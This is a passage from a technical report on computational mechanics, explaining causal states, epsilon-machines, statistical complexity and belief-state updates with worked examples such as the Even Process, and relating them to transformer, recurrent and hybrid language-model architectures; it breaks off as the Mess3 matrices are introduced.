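# Computational mechanics as an architecture-independent theory of prediction, and what it implies for neural networks

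## Background: sequences, predictors and network designs

Computational mechanics is the branch of physics that studies what an observer must remember about the past of a random process to predict its future as well as possible. The answer depends only on the statistics of the process. Physicists developed the theory from the 1980s onwards, mostly with chaotic systems in mind. Since 2024, researchers have applied it to neural networks. A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), which is the kind of task the theory covers. If the theory holds, it constrains the internal workings of any network that predicts well, whatever its design.

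### Processes and the cost of predicting them

A stochastic process is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The tokens may be pieces of text, readings from an instrument or tosses of a coin. The process is stationary if the probabilities do not depend on position, so the string 0110 is as likely to begin at the thousandth token as at the first. Books are not quite stationary, since they open with title pages and close with indexes, but assuming stationarity makes much of the mathematics easier.

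For a network, the process is the distribution of token sequences it trains on. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who co-founded the research organisation Simplex, illustrated this with the board game Othello in episode 36 of AXRP, an AI-safety podcast. A transformer that learns Othello has to predict a string of tokens, though a researcher may think of the game as squares on a board.

Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a token is. If token $x$ has probability $p(x)$, then

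$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has about 0.81. A predictor that works with the wrong probabilities $q$ pays more than the entropy. Its average cost is the cross-entropy,

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q),$$

where the extra term $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Someone who treats the three-in-four coin as fair pays 1 bit per toss, about 0.19 more than necessary.

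Engineers train language models to minimize this loss. At each position in the training text, the network outputs its probabilities for the next token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. The lowest possible average loss is the entropy rate of the process, which is the average entropy of the next token given the whole past. A network reaches it only if its probabilities match the true ones after essentially every context. The loss does not constrain how the network computes its probabilities.

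### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a source that moves at random among states the observer cannot see and emits a token at each move. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, specify such a source with one matrix per token. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the matrix for token $x$ is the probability that the source, now in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$:

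$$T^{(x)}_{ij} = \Pr(x, s_j \mid s_i).$$

Take two states, A and B, and two tokens, 0 and 1. From A the source either emits 0 and stays put or emits 1 and moves to B, with probability one half each. From B it always emits 1 and returns to A. With A as the first row and column, the matrices are

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

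This source always produces an even number of 1s between any two 0s, and physicists call it the Even Process. The sum of the two matrices, $T$, gives the probability of moving from one state to another, whichever token is produced. The row vector $\pi$ that $T$ leaves unchanged gives the long-run share of time in each state, here (2/3, 1/3). Multiplying $\pi$ by the matrix for each token in turn and adding up the entries of the result gives the probability of any string. The string 0110 has probability 1/12, and 010 has probability zero because a single 1 cannot occur between two 0s.

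Two thirds of the tokens are 1s, so a predictor that ignores the past can do no better than about 0.92 bits per token. A predictor can identify the source's current state by tracking whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in state A and is certain in state B, so this predictor averages two thirds of a bit per token. One bit of memory therefore lowers the average by about a quarter of a bit per token. No fixed window of recent tokens can always identify the state, because a run of 1s can be longer than any window.

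Paul Riechers, a physicist and Simplex's other co-founder, said on AXRP that the theory applies to data from any source, such as a grammar or a set of differential equations, and that it is a common misconception that an HMM must have produced the data. The HMM describes how an ideal observer's knowledge changes from token to token. Such a description always exists if infinitely many states are allowed, although nobody can write down an infinite table for English.

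### How networks carry the past forward

A transformer keeps a record of every token and looks things up in it. Each token becomes a vector, and each layer reads from that vector and adds its own output to it; researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. At position $t$ an attention head computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares the query with the keys of all positions up to $t$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

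$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts} v_s, \qquad a_{ts} \propto \exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}),$$

where $d$ is the length of the key. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Because the keys and values of all past tokens stay available, the memory grows with the text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, put it at 512 mebibytes for a single standard attention layer at a context of about 32,000 tokens.

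A recurrent neural network (RNN) carries a vector of fixed size, its state, and updates it at every token. In the simplest ("vanilla") version, the new state is $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$, where $x_t$ is the current input. Because the whole state passes through this function at each step, traces of distant tokens tend to fade, and so does the training signal needed to learn to keep them. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second vector, the cell, with the update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$, where $\tilde c_t$ is the proposed new content and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ have entries between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current input and the previous state. Keeping the forget gate $f_t$ near 1 preserves old content almost unchanged over many steps. A third gate controls how much of the cell reaches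 the rest of the network. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) gets a similar effect with one vector and two gates by blending the old state with a proposed new one. In all three designs, each step needs the result of the previous one, which makes training on long texts slow.

State-space models also carry a state of fixed size, but their update is linear in that state: $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, with output $y_t = C_t h_t$. Because there is no squashing function between steps, a computer can combine many steps at once and process a training text in parallel. Earlier state-space models applied the same update at every position. Mamba, the best-known recent one, makes the update depend on the current token, so one token can clear part of the state and another can leave it almost unchanged.

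The Even Process illustrates the difference. An RNN could store the one useful bit, whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd, by flipping it at each 1 and clearing it at each 0. A transformer could instead attend to the most recent 0 and compute the bit from its distance. Both would have the same information about the past, but they would obtain it through quite different mechanisms.

### Designs that mix attention and recurrence

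According to Merrill and colleagues' summary of the theoretical work, transformers lack the expressive power to do state tracking robustly (keeping a variable up to date as each token changes it), while recurrent networks struggle to copy and recall because their state is bounded. Hybrid models combine the two designs, an idea older than the transformer. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) points out that attention began as an addition to recurrent encoder-decoder networks.

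Many current hybrids use a recurrent layer that stores a matrix $M$, a kind of lookup table from keys to values. At each token, Gated DeltaNet, a common version, first shrinks the table by a forgetting factor $\alpha_t$. It then reads off what the table returns for the current key and writes in a correction towards the new value:

$$M_t = \alpha_t M_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t M_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

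The factor $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the correction. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) also describes Kimi Delta Attention, which gives each dimension of the key its own forgetting factor, so the layer can drop some content quickly and keep the rest.

The proportions and wiring vary considerably. Qwen3.5 alternates between whole layers of each type, with 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers in a 24-layer stack, whereas Falcon-H1 runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side within each layer and adds the results; *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) compares the two. NVIDIA announced a family of Mamba–transformer hybrids in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). The largest has 550 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives speed as the reason for the design, which reduces both the computation for attention and the storage of keys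 and values. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on its Kimi blog in July 2026, with Kimi Delta Attention as a main component. K3.1 Pro, which Kimi announced in October, is the same model after further training and is among the strongest models with downloadable weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five small research models in which 80% of the layers are Gated DeltaNet and 20% are full attention.

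Besides using less memory, hybrids can learn from less data. Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid that matched an existing, largely comparable transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, using 49% fewer training tokens. They also say the field has not yet agreed on whether hybrids justify the cost and risk of switching. The makers of the leading closed models mostly keep their designs private, so the trend is visible only in open models.

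A network without attention can predict almost as well as one with it. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an attention-free Mamba model to imitate a transformer with about a billion parameters. The Mamba model reached a perplexity of 14.01, compared with the transformer's 13.86. Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits, so the gap is under 0.02 bits per prediction, though larger gaps remained on some tasks. Because the Mamba model learned from the transformer, the result is not evidence that the two designs would reach the same predictions independently.

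### Mechanistic interpretability and its objects

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network by finding out what its parts do and explaining its behaviour as a computation they carry out together. A typical result is a circuit, a small set of components with an account of what each passes to the next. Researchers test the account by intervening, such as by switching off a component and checking whether the behaviour disappears. A well-known finding in transformers is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

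Researchers can switch off parts of any network, but which parts it has depends on its design. A pure Mamba model has no attention heads, so an explanation in terms of heads cannot carry over to it directly. In a hybrid model, such an explanation covers only part of the computation. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid language models the softmax attention layers perform the lookup, while the linear-attention layers, which are recurrent, build the query that determines what to look up.

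Even the residual stream is changing. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, points out that DeepSeek V4 widened it and that Kimi K3 connects it across layers with attention weights. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that the running sum in the original form of Kimi's scheme resets at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and presents a variant that never resets it. Work on circuits may therefore need redoing when the design changes. It is still useful, because engineers can use a circuit to find which component to edit, and they can't do that with a theory of the process alone.

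### Where the theory came from, and what "model-agnostic" means

Chaos theory had shown that even a system with deterministic equations can be predictable only up to a finite horizon, and physicists wanted to know how well anyone could predict within that limit. In 1986 Peter Grassberger proposed measuring the complexity of a process by the information an observer must store to forecast it optimally. In 1989 James Crutchfield and Karl Young named this measure statistical complexity and tied it to the reconstruction of minimal predictive machines from data. In 2001 Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved the central theorems about causal states, the classes of pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future. Riechers, on AXRP, drew attention to a corollary in that paper which, in modern terms, says that a system that predicts the next token as well as possible also predicts the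 entire future as well as possible. The name "computational mechanics" contrasts with statistical mechanics because the focus shifts from how random a system is to how it stores and processes information.

In 2024, Shai and colleagues applied computational mechanics to trained transformers by calculating a geometric pattern from an HMM and then looking for it in a network's activations.

This report calls a result "model-agnostic" if one can derive it from the process without reference to the predictor, whereas in machine learning the term often describes a tool that treats a network as a black box. For example, predicting the Even Process requires knowing whether the count of 1s is odd or even, and one can derive this requirement from two small matrices before choosing a network. Whether a particular network meets the requirement, in which layer and by what mechanism, depends on the network.

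## Finding the minimal predictive states of a process

In the Even Process, the useful fact about the past is easy to spot. Computational mechanics defines it for any stationary process. Two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probability distribution over futures, and a predictor needs to remember only which equivalence class contains the actual past.

### Grouping pasts by the futures they imply

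Every method of prediction sorts pasts into classes. A forecaster who looks only at the last token, for example, puts all pasts that end in that token in one class. Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield point out in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* that finding an optimal predictor therefore consists largely of finding the right classes. Given the classes, the best prediction for each one is its distribution of futures.

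Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, which a journal published in 2001, choose the classes as follows. Let $u$ and $v$ be two pasts, each reaching back indefinitely. They are equivalent, written $u \sim v$, if

$$\Pr(w \mid u) = \Pr(w \mid v) \quad \text{for every finite string } w$$

of tokens that could come next. The map $\epsilon$ takes each past to the class of all pasts equivalent to it, $\epsilon(u) = \{v : v \sim u\}$. These classes are the causal states.

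The definition covers every string because two pasts can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for longer strings. Take a source that repeats 001 forever. The next token is certainly 0 both after 1 and after 10, so a test on the next token alone would merge the two pasts. But the next two tokens are 00 after 1 and 01 after 10. The process has three causal states, and the next-token test finds only two. In general, one can build the causal states in stages, grouping pasts by their next-token probabilities, subdividing the groups by the probabilities of the next two tokens, and so on to the limit. The number of causal states may be finite or infinite, and some processes have a continuum of them.

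Matrices describe the transitions between causal states just as they do in a hidden Markov model, with causal states in place of hidden states. The causal states and these matrices together make up the epsilon-machine.

An epsilon-machine is unifilar: the current causal state and the next token determine the next causal state. To see why, suppose $u$ and $v$ are equivalent and the token $x$ follows. For any later string $w$,

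$$\Pr(w \mid ux) = \frac{\Pr(xw \mid u)}{\Pr(x \mid u)}.$$

Both quantities on the right are probabilities of futures given $u$, and they do not change if $v$ replaces $u$. So $ux$ and $vx$ also give the same probabilities of futures and belong to the same causal state. An observer who knows the current causal state can therefore update it from each new token alone. Many hidden Markov models lack this property, because the same token can lead from one hidden state to several others.

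Shalizi and Crutchfield say that they use "causal" in the weakest sense available, that of one kind of event regularly following another. A causal state is a class of pasts, and it need not correspond to any physical part of the source or even involve time. For example, in *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?*, Aguilar (2026) applies the same equivalence relation to chains of magnetic spins, with the left half of the chain as the "past", and uses the resulting classes to define a pattern.

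### Why no other set of states does better

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states with every other way of sorting pasts into classes. Let $S$ be the current causal state, $R$ the current class under one of the alternatives, and $X^L$ the next $L$ tokens. Then $H[X^L \mid R]$ is the average uncertainty about those tokens once $R$ is known.

By the optimality theorem, no rival predicts better than the causal states, for futures of any length:

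$$H[X^L \mid R] \ge H[X^L \mid S] \quad \text{for all } L.$$

Because $R$ is a function of the past, and discarding information cannot reduce uncertainty, $R$ predicts no better than the whole past does. The causal state, by definition, gives the same probabilities for the future as the whole past, so no $R$ can predict better than the causal state.

By the minimality theorem, any rival $R$ that predicts as well as the causal states $S$ at every length $L$ has at least as much entropy, $H[R] \ge H[S]$. The proof relies on the fact that pooling different distributions raises uncertainty, which is also why ignoring the state raises a predictor's loss on the Even Process by a quarter of a bit per token. A rival that predicts this well therefore cannot mix pasts from different causal states, except perhaps for a set of pasts with total probability zero. It can only divide the causal states into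 smaller pieces. Each piece determines the causal state, so $S = g(R)$ for some function $g$, and a function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable itself.

The exact number of 1s since the last 0 is such a finer rival, because only the parity of that number matters for prediction. The count is zero with probability 1/3, one or two with probability 1/6 each, three or four with probability 1/12 each, and so on, which gives an entropy of 2.918 bits, compared with 0.918 bits for parity. Remembering the exact count therefore takes two more bits of memory and doesn't improve any prediction.

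The uniqueness theorem covers a rival that ties on both prediction and entropy. It must be the same partition under different labels, again apart from pasts of probability zero. The proof uses the identity

$$H[S] - H[S \mid R] = H[R] - H[R \mid S].$$

Because $S$ is a function of $R$, $H[S \mid R]$ is zero. If $H[S] = H[R]$, then $H[R \mid S]$ is zero too, so $R$ is also a function of $S$ and the two sets of classes match one to one.

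"Minimal" has a narrow meaning here because the theorems only compare ways of sorting pasts. A nonunifilar generator of the process can have fewer hidden states than the process has causal states. Aguilar also mentions quantum versions of epsilon-machines that need much less memory for some spin chains.

The minimal set of states also depends on the task. Causal states are minimal for predicting futures of all lengths. To predict only the next token of the repeating sequence 001, two classes are enough, with an entropy of 0.918 bits, compared with 1.585 bits for the three causal states. But a predictor that remembers only its current class can't always work out the next class from the token it sees. If it knows only that the next token is 0, and then sees that 0, it can't tell whether another 0 or a 1 follows.

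Shalizi and colleagues prove that if a set of classes predicts the next token optimally and is unifilar, meaning that the current class and the next token determine the next class, then it predicts the entire future optimally. To find the probability of a longer sequence, one predicts a token, updates the class with it, predicts again, and multiplies the probabilities. An optimal next-token predictor that must update its memory from that memory and the new token alone therefore has to distinguish pasts at least as finely as the causal states do.

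### Entropy rate, statistical complexity and excess entropy

The entropy rate $h_\mu$ is one of three quantities, all in bits, that summarise an epsilon-machine. It measures the randomness that remains in the next token given the whole past, and is the limit of $H[X^L]/L$ as the string length $L$ grows. It also equals $H[X^1 \mid S]$, the average uncertainty about the next token given the causal state, so one can compute it from an epsilon-machine by averaging over the states. This direct calculation does not work in general for a hidden Markov model that is not unifilar.

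The statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states themselves,

$$C_\mu = H[S] = -\sum_i \pi_i \log_2 \pi_i,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the long-run share of time in state $i$. It measures how much an optimal predictor must remember about the past on average. The minimality theorem is what makes it a property of the process. Without that theorem, anyone could inflate the figure by adding useless states.

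The excess entropy $E$ is the mutual information between the entire past and the entire future, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It can be much smaller than $C_\mu$ but never larger, because the causal state contains everything the past reveals about the future. Crutchfield (2025), in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, calls the difference $C_\mu - E$ the crypticity. It measures how much of the stored information an observer could not recover from the tokens that follow.

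Past flips of a fair coin don't help predict the next one, so its $C_\mu$ and $E$ are both zero, though its entropy rate is 1 bit per flip. A source that alternates 0 and 1 has an entropy rate of zero, but predicting it requires remembering the last symbol, so $C_\mu$ and $E$ are both 1 bit. A process can therefore have high statistical complexity and low randomness, or the reverse.

### The Even Process in full

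The source leaves state A half the time and always returns from B at the next token. Only A can emit a 0, and the source stays in A when it does. Each 1 after that switches the state, so the source is in A if the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, and in B if it is odd. Infinite pasts containing only 1s have probability zero and can be ignored. Since a 0 can come next only from A, the two kinds of past give different probabilities for the next token, and the process has exactly two causal states. These coincide with the hidden states because the source is already unifilar.

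In the long run, the share of time in each state must stay constant from one token to the next:

$$\pi_A = \tfrac12 \pi_A + \pi_B, \qquad \pi_B = \tfrac12 \pi_A, \qquad \pi_A + \pi_B = 1.$$

The solution is $\pi_A = 2/3$ and $\pi_B = 1/3$. The next token is a fair coin toss in A and certain in B, so

$$h_\mu = \tfrac23 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot 0 = \tfrac23 \text{ bit per token},$$

$$C_\mu = -\tfrac23 \log_2 \tfrac23 - \tfrac13 \log_2 \tfrac13 \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

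A device that tracks one copy of the process still needs one binary digit. The figure of 0.918 bits is below 1 because the states are not equally common, so a record of many copies together could use fewer than one binary digit per copy on average. The entropy of a single token, for an observer who ignores the past, is also 0.918 bits. The two values match by coincidence, because the even odds in A make two thirds of the tokens 1s, and the process also spends two thirds of its time in A.

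The excess entropy of the Even Process equals its statistical complexity because the future always reveals the present state. If an even number of 1s comes before the next 0, the source is in A now, and if the number is odd, it is in B. Swapping the two tokens that A can emit gives the Golden Mean Process, which never produces two 0s in a row. From A, the source emits 1 and stays there or emits 0 and moves to B, and B still emits 1 and returns to A. The last token identifies the present state, but the future often doesn't. Either state can emit a 1, and the source is in A afterwards in both cases, so later tokens can't show which state it started in. The excess entropy is therefore less than the statistical complexity.

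| Process | Entropy rate | Statistical complexity | Excess entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Golden Mean | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| Even | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

The Golden Mean and Even Processes are equally random, and predicting them optimally requires the same amount of memory. In the Golden Mean Process, however, the past and the future share only about a quarter of a bit of information, so a researcher who measured only that would underestimate how much a predictor has to store.

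A window of one token is enough to identify the state of the Golden Mean Process, but no finite window is always enough for the Even Process, because the window may contain only 1s. From either state, the Even Process emits two 1s in a row with probability 1/2 and returns to the state it started in. A window of $2m$ 1s therefore occurs with probability $2^{-m}$ and leaves the odds of A to B unchanged at two to one. After such a window, the predictor gives a 0 a probability of 1/3, when the true probability is 1/2 in state A and zero in state B.

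In those cases the predictor's average loss is 0.918 bits instead of 0.667. Averaged over all positions, the extra loss is about $0.252 \times 2^{-k/2}$ bits per token for an even window length $k$, and about $0.208 \times 2^{-(k-1)/2}$ for odd $k$. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) also describes an extra loss that vanishes only in the limit. Summed over all window lengths from $k = 0$, the extra loss is 0.918 bits, which is the excess entropy again. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* explains that a regularity in the process looks like extra randomness to an observer whose window is too short.

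In practice, though, a long window predicts nearly as well. With a window of ten tokens, the loss is about 0.008 bits per token above the optimum, and with twenty it is about 0.0002 above. The theorems describe exactly optimal prediction and don't quantify how much each bit of memory improves prediction.

If A instead emits 0 with probability $p$, then $C_\mu = H(1/(2-p))$ and $h_\mu = H(p)/(2-p)$ (*Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes*, 2009). Here $H(q)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. At $p = 0.01$ the output is almost entirely 1s, and an optimal predictor must store nearly one bit. But storing the parity lowers the average loss by only about 0.005 bits per token compared with ignoring it.

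### Estimating the machine from data

All of this assumes known probabilities. When they are unknown, one has to estimate the causal states from a sample. Shalizi and colleagues do this with an algorithm called causal-state splitting reconstruction (CSSR). It starts with the simplest hypothesis, a single state in which the past is irrelevant, and adds states only when a statistical test indicates they are needed.

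The algorithm works with suffixes, the last few tokens of a past. In each round it extends the suffixes one token further back and counts which tokens followed each of them in the data. If the next-token frequencies after an extended suffix are compatible with those of the state containing the shorter suffix it came from, the extended suffix joins that state. Otherwise it joins another existing state that fits, or a new one if none does. After processing suffixes of the maximum length $L_{\max}$, the algorithm discards transient states, which the process eventually leaves for good. Finally, it makes the machine unifilar by splitting any state in which two suffixes lead to different states on the same token, and repeats this until no such state remains.

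The final step is essential because the counts cover only the next token. In the repeating sequence 001, the suffixes 1 and 10 are both followed by 0, but the token after that is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. *Topological phase transition in chaotic optomechanical systems* (2026), which reconstructs epsilon-machines from the motion of a simulated physical system, distinguishes two histories for this reason.

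Shalizi and colleagues demonstrate the method on 10,000 tokens from the Even Process, with a maximum length of 3 and a significance level of 0.01. The observed frequencies are close to the exact values, which one can work out from the two-state source:

| Last tokens seen | Share followed by 1 in the sample | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.669 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0.752 | 3/4 |
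| 01 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.671 | 2/3 |
| 011 | 0.508 | 1/2 |
| 111 | 0.751 | 3/4 |

The algorithm first forms four states, one for each distinct probability. The states with probabilities 2/3 and 3/4 contain only suffixes without a 0, where the observer doesn't yet know the parity. Once a 0 appears, the process never returns to these states, so the algorithm drops them. States A and B remain, with estimated probabilities of 0.497 and 0.503 for the two moves out of A and 1.000 for the move out of B.

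A maximum length of 3 is enough, even though a window of three tokens is not enough to predict the process. The suffixes only have to identify the states and the transitions between them, and the unifilar machine then tracks the parity of runs of any length. Length 2 is too short because, to find where B goes on a 1, the algorithm appends a 1 to the suffix 01 and looks up the last two tokens, 11. That suffix mixes pasts from both states, so the algorithm gets the transition wrong. Algorithms that build variable-length Markov models give each state a single suffix. State A contains the suffixes 0, 011, 01111 and so on, so such an algorithm keeps adding states without limit as the permitted length grows.

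The user of CSSR chooses the maximum suffix length and the significance level. If the maximum length is too short for some causal state to have an identifying suffix, neither CSSR nor any other method restricted to suffixes of that length can recover the machine in general. If it is too long, most suffixes occur only a few times, so their frequencies are unreliable and the tests tend to create spurious states, which the final step then multiplies.

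The amount of data limits how long a history $L$ can be used. The number of length-$L$ strings with appreciable probability grows roughly as $2^{L h_\mu}$, so the usable length grows only as the logarithm of the sample size $N$. A cautious rule is to keep $L$ below $\log_k N$, where $k$ is the number of different tokens. For a sample of 10,000 binary tokens, this allows histories of up to about 13 tokens. *The Computational Structure of Spike Trains* (2010), which applies CSSR to the firing of neurons, chooses $L$ using the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that penalises a model for its number of parameters.

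The significance level is the probability that the test separates two samples that come from the same distribution. A high level produces states that reflect only sampling noise. A low level merges states that really differ, unless the sample is large enough to reveal the difference. The choice of level stops mattering with unlimited data. Shalizi and colleagues prove that, for a process with finitely many causal states and a sufficient maximum length, the probability of getting the wrong states falls exponentially with the sample size. Errors in the transition probabilities shrink more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. At a significance level of 0.001, CSSR never found the correct machine for the Even Process from 100 tokens and found it only sporadically from 1,000. The estimated number of states can be too high or too low, so it does not necessarily approach the true number from one side.

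The same arithmetic rules out using CSSR directly on text. For ten trillion tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the cautious rule permits histories of only two tokens. Text is much more predictable than its vocabulary size implies, so the actual maximum length is higher, but it still grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

### What the theory assumes

Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the exact probabilities of all strings are known. They also assume that the process is stationary and produces a single sequence of discrete tokens in discrete time steps, with no spatial extent, and that the predictor has access only to the past of that process. They expected most of the results to extend to continuous values and continuous time, with more complicated mathematics.

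*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) extends causal states from processes predicted only from their own past to systems that receive inputs. Two histories of actions and observations belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every possible sequence of future actions. In the paper's example, an environment has a hidden bit, which one action resets at random and another holds fixed, and each observation is a noisy reading of the bit. Because the holding action can be repeated any number of times, the environment has infinitely many causal states. When a controller with three memory states chooses the actions, arbitrarily long runs of holding never occur, and the combined process of actions and observations has finitely many causal states. The minimal memory therefore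 depends on which sequences of future actions the predictor has to handle.

Stationarity is harder to give up. Suppose a source behaves like the Even Process for its first thousand tokens, after which the probability of a 0 in state A drops from 1/2 to 1/100. After a past that ends in 0, the probability of another 0 now depends on the position in the sequence, so the past alone no longer determines the causal state. Adding the position to the state restores correct predictions, but then no state recurs, the long-run shares $\pi_i$ do not exist, and the statistical complexity has no single value. Estimation also fails, because counts from the whole sequence give an average probability that was correct at no point in it. Shalizi and Crutchfield grant that most of their results extend formally to non-stationary processes, but doubt that the extensions have much content. CSSR requires slightly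 less than stationarity. The probabilities of the future given the past must not change over time, but the pasts themselves may become more or less common.

If a stationary process is not ergodic, a single long run does not display all of its behaviour, so reconstruction from that run can miss causal states. Crutchfield gives the example of a source that chooses at the start, with equal probability, either to toss a fair coin forever or to emit only 1s. Each alternative has one causal state, but the mixture has infinitely many. A 0 identifies the source as the coin, but after $k$ 1s in a row the probability that it is the coin is $1/(2^k + 1)$, and every value of $k$ gives a different forecast. These extra states are all transient, so reconstruction from one long run would discard them and return a one-state machine for whichever alternative that run contained. An observer who starts from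 the first token needs them to keep track of the probability of each source until a 0 appears.

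## Computing beliefs when the source is hidden

In the Even Process, the tokens reveal the hidden state once a 0 has appeared. But if a hidden Markov model is not unifilar, the observer may never be sure of the current state. The best the observer can do then is keep a belief state, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

### Why prediction can need more states than generation

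Another source with two states, A and B, always emits 1 from A and either stays there or moves to B with equal probability. From B it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020) call it the Simple Nonunifilar Source in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*.

A 0 always leaves the source in A. Each 1 after that makes it more likely that the source has moved to B. After $n$ 1s, the probability of A is $1/(n+1)$ and that of B is $n/(n+1)$, so the probability that the next token is 0 is

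$$\frac{n}{2(n+1)} = 0,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac38,\ \ldots$$

Each value of $n$ gives a different forecast, so each is a separate causal state. In the Even Process, by contrast, remembering the exact number of 1s did not improve the forecast. A source with two states therefore generates a process with infinitely many causal states. The entropy of the source's state is 1 bit, while the statistical complexity of the process is about 2.71 bits.

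The difference arises because the observer, unlike the source, has to infer the current state. According to Shai and colleagues, a predictor must learn the structure of the source and also work out its current state from the tokens seen so far. An observer who knows every transition probability still has to do the second task. *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2021) distinguishes predictive models from merely generative ones, which produce the right sequences but may have states that are no use for forecasting. Converting a nonunifilar model into a unifilar one usually results in infinitely many states, according to *Divergent Predictive States* (2021).

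Finite data can only support a finite number of those states. In *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) fitted epsilon-machines to samples from the Simple Nonunifilar Source. The machines' average number of states grew roughly as the logarithm of the sample size.

### The update rule and the mixed-state presentation

Write the belief as a row vector $\eta$ with one entry per hidden state. When the token $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

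$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Entry $j$ of $\eta T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the source emits $x$ and ends up in state $j$. These entries add up to the probability of $x$, which is the denominator, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one. Before any token arrives, the belief is $\pi$, the long-run share of time in each state.

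Repeating this calculation produces the mixed-state presentation. Starting from $\pi$, we compute the probability of each possible next token and the belief that token leads to. We add these beliefs to a list, merge duplicates, and do the same for every new belief until no more appear.

For the Even Process, the procedure soon stops producing new beliefs. The initial belief is (2/3, 1/3). A 0 changes it to (1, 0), certainty about A, and a 1 changes it to (1/2, 1/2). From (1/2, 1/2), a 0 also leads to (1, 0), and another 1 leads back to (2/3, 1/3). Once the observer is certain, the belief only moves between (1, 0) and (0, 1). There are four belief states, including the two transient ones that CSSR found in the sample and then discarded.

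The mixed-state presentation is always unifilar, because the current belief and the next token determine the next belief. That makes it a predictive model, though not necessarily the smallest one. Marzen and Crutchfield state that when the hidden Markov model has the fewest states that can generate the process, the recurrent belief states (those that remain possible after arbitrarily long contexts) correspond exactly to the causal states.

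Without that assumption, the correspondence can fail. Jurgens and Crutchfield construct a source with two hidden states and two tokens in which each token has the same probability from either state. The tokens still carry information about the hidden state, so the belief keeps changing. Its possible values form a Cantor set, the uncountable set that remains after removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. But all these beliefs give the same forecast, because the process is a biased coin with a single causal state.

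Finding out whether beliefs need merging therefore requires comparing the futures they imply. Jurgens and Crutchfield propose a quick check of whether different beliefs always give different probabilities for the next token. They conjecture that a mixed-state presentation that passes is minimal, and they describe the general question for infinite presentations as open.

### The Mess3 process

Mess3, the standard test case in the work on neural networks, has three hidden states (1, 2 and 3) and three tokens (a, b and c). At each step the source stays in its state with probability $1-2x$ or moves to each of the other two with probability $x$. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability $\alpha$, or each of the other two tokens with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. A higher $\alpha$ makes the tokens more informative about the state, and a lower $x$ makes the states last longer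 (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*).

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the source stays put with probability 0.7, and the matching token has probability 0.6. The matrices are

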